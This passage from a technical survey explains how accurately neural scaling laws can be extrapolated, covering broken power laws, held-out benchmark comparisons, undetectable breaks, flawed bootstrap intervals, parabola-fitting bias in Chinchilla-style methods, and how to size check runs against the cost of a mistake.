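Caballero and colleagues compared the broken power law with four simpler formulas. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) had collected the first three from earlier work and added the fourth. In the table, E is the floor, G is the score for guessing, and the other letters are positive constants.

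| Name | Formula | Can rise and fall | Can have an inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | y = A·x^−α | No | No |
| Power law with a floor | y = E + A·x^−α | No | No |
| Shifted power law | y = A·(1/x + g)^α | No | No |
| Sigmoid-like | (y − E)/(G − y)^k = A·x^−α | No | Yes |

The derivatives explain the first two rows. The slope of A·x^−α is −αA·x^−(α+1), which is negative at every scale, so y never rises. The second derivative is α(α+1)A·x^−(α+2), which is always positive, so the curve falls more and more slowly. It therefore can't have an inflection, a point where an accelerating fall begins to slow down. Adding a floor changes neither derivative, and the derivatives of the shifted power law have the same signs.

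The sigmoid-like formula can fit a curve that starts flat near the score from random guessing, accelerates and then slows down. It cannot fit a curve that falls and then rises, because such a curve passes through some values of y twice and the formula gives exactly one x for each y.

Curves that change direction and curves with an inflection both occur in practice. In double descent, error falls as a model grows, rises for a while, then falls again. Caballero and colleagues fitted this pattern in translation models using two breaks. Their example of an inflection comes from a small model learning to add four-digit numbers.

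### Choosing the number of breaks

The fitting procedure finds rough values of the constants with a grid search, then refines them with least squares. To choose n, the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest runs in the fit window, fitting the remaining runs with different values of n, and keeping the n that best predicts the runs set aside. An experimenter can use the same test to decide whether to drop the smallest runs. For example, if a curve has a sharp break followed by a gradual one, it may be better to discard the runs up to the sharp break and fit only the gradual one.

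This test can't detect breaks beyond the largest run. It also requires many runs, because a curve with even one break has six constants to fit. In one set of examples, Caballero and colleagues fitted published scores for the seven smallest sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and predicted the scores for the eighth and largest. They chose tasks on which scores varied little between random seeds, and they say many other tasks would need considerably more than seven points.

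*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) chose between formulas with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra constant. The criterion favoured a power law with one break for the amount of data and an unbroken power law with a floor for the number of parameters. The chosen broken formula had no floor and in effect fixed f at 1. This left it with three constants, the same number as a power law with a floor, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the preference for a break. However, the criterion measures how well a formula describes existing runs, and a formula that describes them well can still extrapolate badly.

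Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on increasing amounts of data and fitted the results with a power law plus a floor. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 gave nearly identical curves over the fitted range. An exponent of 0.24 fit these results best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for larger amounts of data.

### Tests on held-out runs

For this reason, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built a benchmark that scores formulas only on runs left out of the fit. The vision part has 72 tasks. Six image models learned from increasing amounts of data and then had to classify pictures from four other collections, given 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples of each class. The language part has 20 tasks, which cover language modelling, translation and BIG-Bench, a collection of varied language tests. Caballero and colleagues counted how often each formula extrapolated best:

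| Formula | Vision tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 2.78% | 10% |
| Power law with a floor | 4.17% | 5% |
| Shifted power law | 9.72% | 10% |
| Sigmoid-like | 13.89% | 0% |
| Broken power law | 69.44% | 75% |

The error measure is the root mean squared log error, the typical difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured values. An error of 0.01 means predictions are typically off by about 1%.

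The benchmark extrapolates by a factor of at most 2, because it fits each formula to the runs with up to half the largest amount of data and tests it on the rest. Caballero and colleagues also show accurate predictions at factors above 10, and one at a factor above 100,000. That one uses OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 and has only one held-out point, GPT-4 itself.

The size of the improvement varies widely. For the largest residual network on ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 10 examples per class, the broken power law was off by 0.7%, the sigmoid-like formula by 3.1% and the power law with a floor by 12.7%. There was much less to gain on the loss of language models, where the power law with a floor was already within 0.17% on all five tasks. The broken power law was the most accurate on three of them, but it was worse than the power law with a floor for the smallest model.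 So the benchmark's evidence for breaks comes mainly from task scores and translation, and we can conclude little from it about the training loss of language models.

The broken power law also failed badly in some cases. On Caltech101, another image collection, it was best on only 8 of 18 tasks. In one case its error was 19%, compared with 8% for a pure power law. After inspecting the plots, Caballero and colleagues suggested that the largest fitted run in such cases lay near or before a break, and that there were too few points to tell a break from noise. If so, the formula can do worse than a pure power law just when someone would want a warning of a break.

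### How much of a break shows in advance

We can calculate how much of a break is visible from below. With one break, define u = (x/d)^(1/f). Taking logarithms of the formula gives

ln(y − a) = ln b − c₀ ln x − c₁f ln(1 + u)

To get the local slope, differentiate with respect to ln x. Since u grows at a rate of u/f, the factor f cancels in the last term:

local slope = −c₀ − c₁ · u/(1 + u)

The fraction u/(1 + u) is the share of the slope change that has already happened. It is close to zero far below the break, exactly one half at x = d, and close to 1 far above. This table gives the share at the largest run in the fit window:

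| Largest run, as a fraction of d | f = 3 | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 44% | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| 1/10 | 32% | 9% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1/100 | 18% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |

At a tenth of the break's scale, the slope has completed 9% of its change if f is 1, but only 0.001% if f is 0.2.

The effect on the loss is smaller still. Suppose the exponent increases by 0.1 at the break. For each of the three smaller values of f, the excess loss at ten times the break's scale is about 21% lower than the first power law predicts. At a tenth of the break's scale, it is 0.95% lower if f is 1, 0.05% lower if f is 0.5 and 0.00002% lower if f is 0.2.

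If the excess loss varies by 0.5% between random seeds, a single run might show the first of these deviations. Reducing the noise to the size of the second would require averaging about 100 runs, and the third would require about 600 million. These counts are too low unless the first power law and the floor are already known exactly. As f approaches zero, the curve becomes two straight lines that meet at a corner, and the runs below the corner contain no information about it. The simple feature model's hidden cutoff poses a similar problem.

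The cause of a break affects its width. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, show that a sum of two power laws is itself a broken power law. If the exponents are p and q, with p larger than q,

b·x^−p + g·x^−q = b·x^−p · [1 + (x/d)^(p−q)], where d = (b/g)^(1/(p−q))

The width f is therefore 1/(p − q). With exponents of 0.5 and 0.2, f is 3.3, and a third of the slope change has happened by a tenth of the break's scale. When a slowly shrinking source of loss becomes larger than one that shrinks faster, the slope changes noticeably well before the break.

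A sum of two falling power laws can only flatten, because the term that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates. If performance starts to improve faster beyond some scale, such a sum can't explain it, and the break may be much sharper.

### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues tested the limit on a break where the curve steepens. They trained a single-block transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples. At each dataset size they averaged over more than 1,000 random seeds, which is feasible only because the model is tiny. The error followed one power law up to about 415 examples and a much steeper one after that.

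The broken power law predicted the largest runs accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the scale of the break. The largest test run was only 1.4 times larger than that. The fit therefore already included data from the new trend when it forecast how that trend would continue.

Noise was part of the problem. When Caballero and colleagues instead fitted noise-free points generated from their original fitted curve, they needed points only up to 415 examples, which is still where the break occurs.

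Caballero and colleagues conclude that when a break is sharp enough, unlimited repeated runs can't make up for a fit window that ends too far below it. They also conclude that if another such break lies well beyond the window, no current method can extrapolate past it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) allow for breaks at random positions in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, but they likewise treat an unexpected break after a falling stretch as too hard to predict. Runs from before a sharp break are also often useless for predicting what happens after it, although Caballero and colleagues found exceptions. In one, the fit had only one point beyond the last break, so the rest of the information had to come from earlier points.

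The claim about unlimited runs holds in practice but not mathematically. As long as f is above zero, every point on the curve depends at least slightly on the break, so enough exact points would determine all six constants. The noise-free simulation probably failed below 415 because of limited numerical precision or the fitting routine. A computer normally stores about 16 digits. If f were 0.05, u would be 10^−20 at a tenth of the break's scale, and the computer would round 1 + u to 1. More digits would fix the simulation but wouldn't help with a real forecast, because no real learning curve follows the formula to 20 decimal places.

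The limit also applies only to forecasts based on the curve. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, for example, could use correlations measured in the text before training to predict a break. Nobody has a comparable theory for addition or for most emergent abilities, the skills for which an early warning would be most valuable.

### Whether a formula with enough breaks can be wrong

A broken power law with enough breaks can match any smooth curve, so a good fit is no evidence that the formula describes how networks learn. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge this flexibility but reply that a few breaks are usually enough and that the formula predicts runs it was not fitted to.

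The held-out results answer part of the objection well. A formula with too many constants tends to fit the noise and extrapolate badly, so if the break were only fitting noise, we would not expect a formula with six constants to beat those with three or four on most of the benchmark. The small number of breaks is weaker evidence, because most of the paper's plots show only the region around a single break, and a short enough stretch of almost any curve needs few breaks.

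But the benchmark supports only a fairly narrow claim, that after a break, the new trend usually continues for at least another factor of 2. Any longer forecast assumes that there are no more breaks, and the formula gives no reason to believe this. Each break has its own position, width and change of slope, and the values for one break can't be used to predict the next. If a large run doesn't match the forecast, one can always add another break to fit it, so a failed forecast doesn't rule out the general formula. This flexibility makes the formula useful for describing curves but much less useful for deciding whether to trust an extrapolation.

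### Breaks in several variables

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* extends the formula to several scale variables and provides a better test of whether flexibility explains its success. For parameters N and tokens D, the basic building block with one break is

b·N^(−p₀)·D^(−q₀) · [1 + (N^p·D^q/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

The break now lies wherever N^p·D^q equals d, so its position in N shifts as D changes. The full formula adds separate terms for the limits each resource imposes, an upper limit such as the score from guessing, and terms for overfitting and badly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate.

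In tests on held-out runs, the unified formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The alternatives included the five-constant formula, its extension from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, and three simplified versions of the unified formula. On Hoffmann and colleagues' training losses, the five-constant formula was off by 1.7% and the unified formula by 0.4%.

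Tests of the simplified versions address the objection about flexibility by showing that the form of the equation also matters. Caballero and colleagues proved that, with unlimited breaks, all three versions can match any continuous curve as closely as the full formula. Yet the best of them performed best on only 21.74% of the vision tasks and 11.11% of the language tasks. The proof doesn't make this a fair comparison, because real fits use few breaks. But a separate test gave the full formula and a simplified one the same number of constants. They fitted the known runs about equally well, with errors of 3.5% and 3.8% respectively, but their errors on held-out runs were 5.1% and 8.1%.

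Caballero and colleagues tested the limit on sharp breaks using sparse parity, where a network sees 40 bits and must learn whether the number of ones among 4 particular bits is odd or even. The loss shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Averaged over more than 100 seeds, the results were regular enough for the formula to extrapolate them accurately. But noise-free simulations showed that the formula still needs fitted runs sufficiently close to a break to predict what lies past it.

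With several variables, though, it may be possible to get close to a break using less compute. Suppose the break lies where N·S² = 10^18, with S the number of training steps. A model with 100 million parameters reaches it after 100,000 steps, and one with 1 million parameters after 1 million steps. At the same batch size, the second run needs only a tenth of the compute. An experimenter could look for the break by training small models for unusually long, provided that their size doesn't prevent them from reaching it.

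### Tests by other researchers

Later comparisons by other groups have been less favourable to both formulas. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a broken power law with one break to predict a language model's score on a task from its loss. They gave it the true loss, so the conversion from loss to score was the only source of error. It was more accurate than a simple S-shaped curve on four of ten benchmarks and less accurate on the other six. A neural network trained on the histories of many earlier models was more accurate than the broken power law on nine. The broken power law and the S-shaped curve both had errors about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models, so a break fitted under one recipe evidently does not transfer well to another.

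Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, included a broken power law with two breaks in a comparison on nine datasets, several of which involved repeated passes over limited data. They held out the runs with the most compute in one test and those with the most data in another. Their own formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 cases, so the broken power law won at most two. Lack of flexibility does not explain this result, since the broken power law had nine constants and their formula had eight. However, Bryant and Liu designed their formula for limited data, and they had to combine several variables into one to apply the broken power law.

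The most recent test covers both formulas. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models that predict how a scene will change as a robot moves. They fitted four formulas to models of 22 million to 2 billion parameters and predicted the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. One of the four was a "second-order" power law,

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

which is the same kind of steadily bending curve that McCourt and colleagues fitted to models trained with hardware faults. The table gives the extrapolation errors, in thousandths of a unit of prediction error, on a real robot (DROID) and in a simulated kitchen (RoboCasa).

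| Formula | DROID | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken power law, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified formula, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The broken power law beat the ordinary one on both datasets, which suggests the bend is real. The second-order law did even better with two fewer constants. The unified formula was the worst of the four on RoboCasa. Zholus and colleagues chose the second-order law because it did best on the same held-out models, so its advantage may be partly luck.

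The second-order law is also a risky basis for long forecasts. With the constants fitted to DROID, the exponent grows without limit, by about 0.11 for every tenfold increase in compute. Below about 10^18 operations, the formula implies that extra compute makes predictions worse. The choice of formula also affects how much improvement seems possible. On RoboCasa, the ordinary power law puts the floor at 0.075, which leaves room for much better models. The second-order and broken power laws both put it at about 0.17, which implies that the largest models are already close to the limit.

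## How large the error of an extrapolation can be

A forecast from a scaling law can be wrong because the training runs were noisy, the fitting method was biased, or the formula had the wrong form. More runs reduce the error from noise and a better method removes the bias, but neither corrects a wrong formula. An undetected break makes the formula wrong and can cause a much larger error than the noise that hides it.

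### Noise in five runs

Suppose a team knows the floor and trains five models with 10^18, 10^18.5, 10^19, 10^19.5 and 10^20 operations. Suppose also that log₁₀ of the excess loss varies between random seeds with a standard deviation σ of 0.01, or about 2.3%. The team fits a straight line to log₁₀ excess loss against u = log₁₀ C and extends it to 10^22.5 operations, an extrapolation factor of 316.

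The forecast from such a line is a weighted sum of the measurements, which Lourie and colleagues use to trace how an error at one scale affects the prediction at another. With K runs, the weight of run j is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S, where S = Σ(u_j − ū)²

Here u* is the target and ū is the mean of the u_j. In the example ū = 19, u* − ū = 3.5 and S = 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5.

| Run (operations) | u_j − ū | Weight | Weight squared |
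|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | −1 | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| 10^18.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10^19 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10^19.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 10^20 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.56 |

The squares add up to 5.10, so the standard error of the line at the target is σ√5.10 = 2.26σ, or 0.0226. Since 10^0.0226 = 1.053, noise alone makes the forecast uncertain by about 5%.

The weights also show which runs need the most care. The middle run hardly affects the forecast, but the smallest has a weight of −1.2. If the team tunes its smallest model badly and gets an excess loss 5% too high, the forecast comes out 5.7% too low. Lourie and colleagues use the same weights to work out how to divide a budget between scales. They recommend doing many runs at the smallest scale, where each run takes the least compute, and accepting larger errors near the middle of the range. They have not yet tested this plan.

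### A break that the runs do not reveal

Suppose the slope changes by δ per decade (a tenfold increase in compute) at 10^19.5 operations. Only the last run lies past the break, by half a decade, so its log excess loss is 0.5δ away from the old line. The team can test for a break by fitting a line to the first four runs and checking whether the fifth is more than two standard errors from it.

For the first four runs, ū = 18.75 and S = 1.25. The line fitted to them has variance σ²(1/4 + 1.25²/1.25) = 1.5σ² at u = 20. The fifth run's own noise adds σ², so the difference between that run and the line has variance 2.5σ² and a standard error of 1.58σ, or 0.0158. The test therefore misses any shift below two standard errors, or 0.0316, which corresponds to a slope change of 0.063 per decade.

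The target is three decades past the break. If the curve has flattened by 0.063 per decade, the log excess loss there is 0.190 higher than the old law predicts, so the excess loss itself is 55% higher (10^0.190 = 1.55). The error in the forecast is smaller, because the fifth run pulls the fitted line towards the new trend. That run is 0.0316 above the old law and has a weight of 1.6, so it raises the forecast by 0.051. The remaining error is 0.139, so the actual excess loss is 38% above the forecast.

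The next table repeats the calculation for other targets.

| Target (operations) | Extrapolation factor | Standard error from noise | Forecast error from a break at the detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 10 | 3.1% | 16% |
| 10^22 | 100 | 4.6% | 30% |
| 10^22.5 | 316 | 5.3% | 38% |
| 10^23 | 1,000 | 6.1% | 46% |
| 10^24 | 10,000 | 7.6% | 64% |

The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give a slope of −0.178 per decade for compute-optimal models, and an excess loss of 0.26 nats at 10^22.5 operations. The slope could therefore fall by about a third without failing the test. If it did, the actual excess loss would be 0.36 nats instead of 0.26, an error about four times the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Reaching the forecast loss at the shallower slope would take about 16 times the planned compute.

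The two-standard-error limit also understates how large a break can go unnoticed. The test catches a break of this size only half the time; a slope change would have to be about 0.115 to be caught 95% of the time. And the limit applies only if the team knows σ. If the team has to estimate σ from the scatter of the first four runs around their line, only two degrees of freedom remain, and a test at the 5% level requires 4.3 standard errors. The slope could then change by 0.136 per decade unnoticed, and the excess loss at the target could be twice the forecast. Repeating a few small runs with different seeds to measure σ avoids most of this loss of sensitivity.

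A sixth run at 10^20.5 operations would lower the limit from 0.063 to 0.038 and the possible forecast error from 38% to 15%. It would use about twice as much compute as the other five runs together. Three repeats of the run at 10^20 would use nearly the same compute, but the limit would be 0.053 and the possible error 25%. Adding a larger run helps more than repeating the largest existing one because the effect of the break grows with distance from it.

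All these limits are proportional to σ. If the excess loss varied by only 0.5% between seeds, the largest undetected slope change would be 0.014 and the forecast error about 7%. A sharp break beyond 10^20 operations would still go undetected.

### Floors that vary from sample to sample

The example understates the error because it assumes the floor is known. Over a hundredfold range of compute, a small error in the floor changes the log excess loss almost linearly in log compute, so an error in the slope can hide it. Suppose we scale the effect of a floor error to equal 1 at the last run. The root sum of squares of its deviations from the best-fitting straight line over the five runs is then only 0.053, while at the target the effect differs from the extrapolated line by 1.12. Fitting the floor therefore multiplies the noise by 1.12/0.053, or about 21. In this linear approximation, the standard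 error of the forecast rises from 5% of the excess loss to roughly half of it.

Lourie and colleagues saw this instability in real training runs. They drew independent samples of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and fitted a separate scaling law to each sample. The laws agreed well near the data, but their floors and their predictions for much larger models varied widely. A moderate extrapolation was accurate in a related experiment, where a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters had a root-mean-square error of only about 0.0045 bits per character at 268 million.

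Unstable fitted floors can reverse a comparison between two designs, because at large enough sizes the design with the lower fitted floor is always predicted to do better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalize the signal before each layer's main computation (pre-norm) with ones that do it afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. Curves fitted with a separate floor for each design predicted that post-norm would eventually do better, but with a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. A shared floor is plausible if the floor is a property of the text, but the runs aren't enough to establish this. Lourie and colleagues therefore give more weight to the comparison near the sizes they tested.

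The error band on any forecast should include this uncertainty. Zhao and Ren plot a 90% band that widens with distance from the fitted runs, and note that the band is valid only if the floor is fixed and the power law is exact.

Researchers can also choose runs that reduce the disagreement between fits. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, split the expected squared error at the target into the uncertainty around each plausible fit and the disagreement between plausible fits, which can match the runs equally well but predict different values at the target. From the runs still within the compute budget, their method repeatedly picks the one expected to reduce the total error most per unit of compute. In tests on 65 scaling formulas from eight kinds of experiment, it often came close to the accuracy of fitting all the available runs while using about 10% of their compute.

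However, the calculation assumes that one formula is correct and only its constants are unknown. All the competing fits use that formula, so their agreement isn't evidence for or against a break that the formula can't represent.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty of a fit by bootstrapping. They resample the original runs with replacement, refit the formula, and repeat this many times. They use the spread of the fitted constants as the estimate.

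The best-known failure of this procedure is in the Chinchilla analysis. Hoffmann and colleagues took the optimal model size to be proportional to C^a, and by fitting the five-constant formula they got an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. When Besiroglu and colleagues bootstrapped the 240 runs they had recovered, they got a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. The original interval is about 50 times narrower. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval that narrow would need 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably trained fewer than 500.

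The cause was the same early stopping that had distorted the constants. The fitting code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers small enough to trigger the optimizer's stopping rule too soon. In each bootstrap refit, the constants barely moved from their starting values, so the refits produced nearly identical constants. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

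Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked the correction by reading the positions of 115 markers from the drawing instructions in the published file. Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred each loss from the colour of a dot, which limited their accuracy to about 0.01. Sun and Xiao's interval for *a* was 0.045 wide, so imprecise colours can't explain the disagreement with the original paper. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the final constants of the main fit, which is a common shortcut. Anyone who bootstraps a scaling law should therefore check that the refits converge.

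Even a correct bootstrap interval leaves out the uncertainty from some choices, such as which runs to include in the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with unusually high losses and estimated the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Including those runs raised the estimate to 1.89, more than two standard errors higher, and raised B from 2,085 to 12,530, although the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

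Besiroglu and colleagues found that, with the corrected uncertainty, their fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10^26 operations or more.

A bootstrap also measures the spread of the fitted curve, not how far a new run will land from it. Bryant and Liu note that the bootstrap interval keeps shrinking as runs accumulate, even if the formula misses every new run by a few percent. They recommend conformal prediction, which builds the interval from the formula's past errors. The experimenter fits the formula to some runs, uses it to predict others, and sorts the errors by size. The limits of a 90% interval around the next prediction are then set by the appropriate cutoffs in that list.

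To estimate the error of a forecast for a run with more data, the experimenter has to collect errors on runs with more data than those in the fit, because errors within the range of the fitted runs are usually smaller. Even then, conformal prediction assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones, and a break in the scaling law between the last calibration run and the target would violate this assumption.

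Another way to check intervals is to count how many outcomes fall inside them. When Hu and colleagues did this for their neural network that predicts task scores from the histories of earlier models, intervals meant to contain 80% of the outcomes contained 77.6%. That is a good result for models like those in the test, but it doesn't guarantee similar coverage for a larger run.

### Parabolas that miss the minimum

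Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that one of the most widely used ways to choose a model's size is biased, so it gives the wrong answer even with perfect data. Experimenters using this method fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes, and fit a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size. They take the lowest point of the parabola as the best size for that budget, repeat this for other budgets, and fit a power law to the best sizes.

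The true curve isn't a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of the model's size divided by the optimal size, and write P = A/N^α and Q = B/D^β for the two losses at the optimum. With compute fixed, the excess loss is

P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw)

At the optimum αP = βQ, so the third derivative at w = 0 is αP(β² − α²), which is zero only if α and β are equal. Otherwise the curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, and the minimum of the best-fitting parabola is in the wrong place.

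If the sampled sizes are centred on the optimum, this shift is the same at every budget, so the fitted exponent is correct but every predicted size is off by the same factor. Czech and colleagues measured the effect on noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla formula, extrapolating from at most 10^21 operations to 10^24. When model sizes ranged from a sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times it, the method underestimated the best number of tokens by 5.1%. With sizes between half and twice the optimum, the error was 0.3%. For a formula whose exponents differed by a factor of three, the errors over the same two ranges were 23% and 1.7%.

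Real experiments are also rarely centred on the optimum, because nobody knows where it is beforehand. If the centre drifts away from the optimum as the budget grows, the estimated exponent is also wrong, and the error grows with the extrapolation factor. In the simulations that combined drift with unequal exponents, errors in the predicted number of tokens reached about 35%. A narrow range of sizes reduces the bias from asymmetry but increases the bias from poor centring, so no single width avoids both.

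Czech and colleagues then applied the method to the published small runs behind Llama 3, Meta's family of models. Training the largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At that budget, the parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the five-constant formula did. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

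The 6.5% estimate assumes that the direct fit is correct, and the asymmetry of the exponents accounts for little of it. In a simulation with Llama 3's nearly equal exponents and a deliberately drifting centre, the waste was only 0.2%. The two methods agreed closely after Czech and colleagues removed budgets where the runs were badly off-centre or the curve was too flat to show a minimum. Most of the 6.5% therefore seems to come from the placement of the runs, which an experimenter can see on the plot before extrapolating.

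Fitting the whole formula directly avoids the parabola but is numerically difficult, because very different values of A and B fit almost equally well. Czech and colleagues propose searching only over α and β, since ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B exactly for any given pair. On noise-free data, this method recovered all five constants almost perfectly.

Even with better fitting, an extrapolation depends on the assumptions behind the formula. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared complete procedures, from selecting runs to the final fit, on language models and on models that match images with text. Each procedure could use runs up to a compute limit and had to predict results at 20 times that limit. No combination of run selection and formula was best on both kinds of model. The five-constant formula failed to predict the best size of the image-text models because it relied on C = 6ND,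 which does not hold for them. A search that concentrated on promising settings found low losses but left the runs too clustered to predict the best size. Instead of new training runs, the benchmark uses a statistical model trained on several thousand checkpoints, so it is better suited to comparing procedures than to measuring small errors.

### Formulas that allow for breaks

None of these repairs helps if the formula has the wrong form. In another test by Videau and colleagues, the additive formula's predictions for high-compute held-out runs near the optimal proportions were off by 3.5% on average, versus 0.9% for the version with an interaction between size and data. A bootstrap of the additive formula would have given a narrow interval around the wrong value.

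A Bayesian method can account for this kind of uncertainty by considering many possible curves. Lee and colleagues generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves and trained a neural network to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. The curves had between zero and three breaks at random positions, and some rose for a while before falling, as in double descent. Given the beginning of a real curve, the network returns a probability distribution over the curve's value at each larger scale, without fitting a formula or choosing a number of breaks.

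The table compares its typical errors with those of two formulas from the previous section, the broken power law and the sigmoid-like formula.

| Test curves | Broken power law | Sigmoid-like formula | Lee and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 4.1% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Language tasks (44) | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Published language-model runs (192) | 10.0% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
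| Double descent (16) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.4% |

The network also assigned higher probability to the actual outcomes than most of the Bayesian alternatives. But on translation its error was 2.5%, compared with 1.8% for the broken power law, and several simpler formulas predicted language-modelling loss at least as well.

The results depend on the prior, which here is the collection of artificial curves. When Lee and colleagues removed all breaks and rises from it, the error on double descent was 7.1%. Adding breaks lowered the error to 5.1%, and then adding rises lowered it to 3.3%. On language tasks, the error was 1.5% with or without breaks, but adding rises increased it to 1.9%, so a prior designed for irregular curves can make forecasts of regular ones worse.

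The prior also excludes a new break after the visible part of a falling curve, which is the event an experimenter most needs to know about. During training, whenever the visible part ended while falling, the hidden part continued the same segment. Including later breaks would have made the intervals very wide. The network's intervals therefore describe the uncertainty of a trend that continues, and they are too narrow if the trend might break.

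A prior could include unseen breaks, but the answer would then depend on how common we think they are. If breaks occur at random at an average rate of 0.05 per decade of compute, the chance of at least one between 10^20 and 10^22.5 operations is 1 − e^(−0.125), or 12%. At 0.2 per decade, it is 39%. We can't determine the rate from the five runs in the example, so we would have to estimate it from other scaling curves.

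### How much data it takes to tell two laws apart

Researchers in other fields have the same difficulty distinguishing exponents that are close together. In cities, total income grows slightly faster than population, and competing theories predict exponents only 0.05 to 0.1 apart. Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, derives the smallest difference that any method of analysis could detect. If deviations from the law are independent and normally distributed, the limit at two standard errors is

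δ_min = 2σ/√S

For cities, S is the sum of how much each city's log population varied over time. A single snapshot of many cities has S = 0, because a difference in exponent can't be distinguished from differences in the cities' starting levels.

For the five training runs, the same formula gives 2 × 0.01/√2.5, or 0.013 per decade. These runs are therefore enough to distinguish two unbroken laws whose slopes differ by 0.013, but a slope change of 0.063 near the edge of the window can go undetected, so a small error bar on the exponent is only weak evidence against a break there.

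The width of the window matters more than the number of runs. For evenly spaced runs, the detectable difference is inversely proportional to the window's width in decades, but only to the square root of the number of runs.

Kirkley applied a more general version of the limit to data from 381 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. A city that is unusually rich for its size tends to stay that way, so its yearly deviations are far from independent. Treating them as independent overstated the precision by a factor of six. With the persistence included, distinguishing theories 0.05 apart takes about two decades of data from all 381 cities with the best possible method, and nearly four decades with the standard one. With data from a single city, it would take centuries to millennia.

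Income also scaled differently across cities than within them over time. The exponent across cities was 1.071 ± 0.018, while the exponent within cities was 1.013 ± 0.040, which is consistent with proportionality. A likely reason for the difference is that productive workers move to large cities. A scaling law fitted across models from different laboratories could go wrong in the same way. If the laboratories with the most compute also have better data or methods, the fitted slope would combine those effects with the effect of scale.

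In the power law relating metabolic rate to body mass, Kirkley found clear differences between five orders of mammals in the multiplying constant, but no reliable differences in the exponent. An experimenter who borrows an exponent from another model family should therefore still measure the constant for the new one.

### Letting the cost of a mistake set the extrapolation factor

How far a team can extrapolate depends on how much error it can accept. In the five-run example, a break at the detection limit causes a 10% error in the excess loss at an extrapolation factor of about 4, and a 30% error at a factor of 100. A team that can accept at most a 10% error should therefore reduce the noise or train larger models before extrapolating beyond a factor of about 4.

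Some decisions tolerate much larger errors than others. Loss changes slowly near the best balance of model size and data, so a moderate mistake in that balance wastes little compute. If 20 tokens per parameter is best, the refitted formula implies that training with 40 wastes about 4% of the compute and training with 4 wastes about 20%. The whole range of ratios that Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out at 10^26 operations is therefore tolerable for some purposes. Deciding whether to train the model at all requires a more accurate forecast, because a wrong prediction of the loss can waste the entire run.

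We can turn this into a rough rule for adding one more check run. If the check run leaves an extrapolation factor of k, it costs 1/k of the main run. Let p be the probability that it reveals a serious problem, and w the share of the main run's compute that this discovery would save. The check pays for itself if

p·w > 1/k

For the misallocation that Czech and colleagues estimated, w is 0.065. A check run at a tenth of the target's compute would use more compute than it saved, even if it were certain to find the misallocation. With an even chance of finding it, k would have to be at least 31. A check for a problem that would waste the whole main run and has a 20% chance of appearing is worthwhile at any k above 5. Mistakes that waste more compute therefore justify check runs much closer to the target's scale. Training a full series of models at a tenth, a hundredth, a thousandth and so on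 of the target's compute adds only about 11% to the total.

This rule accounts only for wasted compute. A developer may also use the forecast to decide what safeguards a model will need, in which case the dangerous error is underestimating the model. If the break in the five-run example steepens the curve instead of flattening it, the excess loss at the target is 27% below the forecast. Reaching that loss at the old slope would have taken about six times as much compute. Check runs used to choose safeguards should therefore be closer to the target than the cost of compute alone would justify.

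## Experiments that change the conditions of a law

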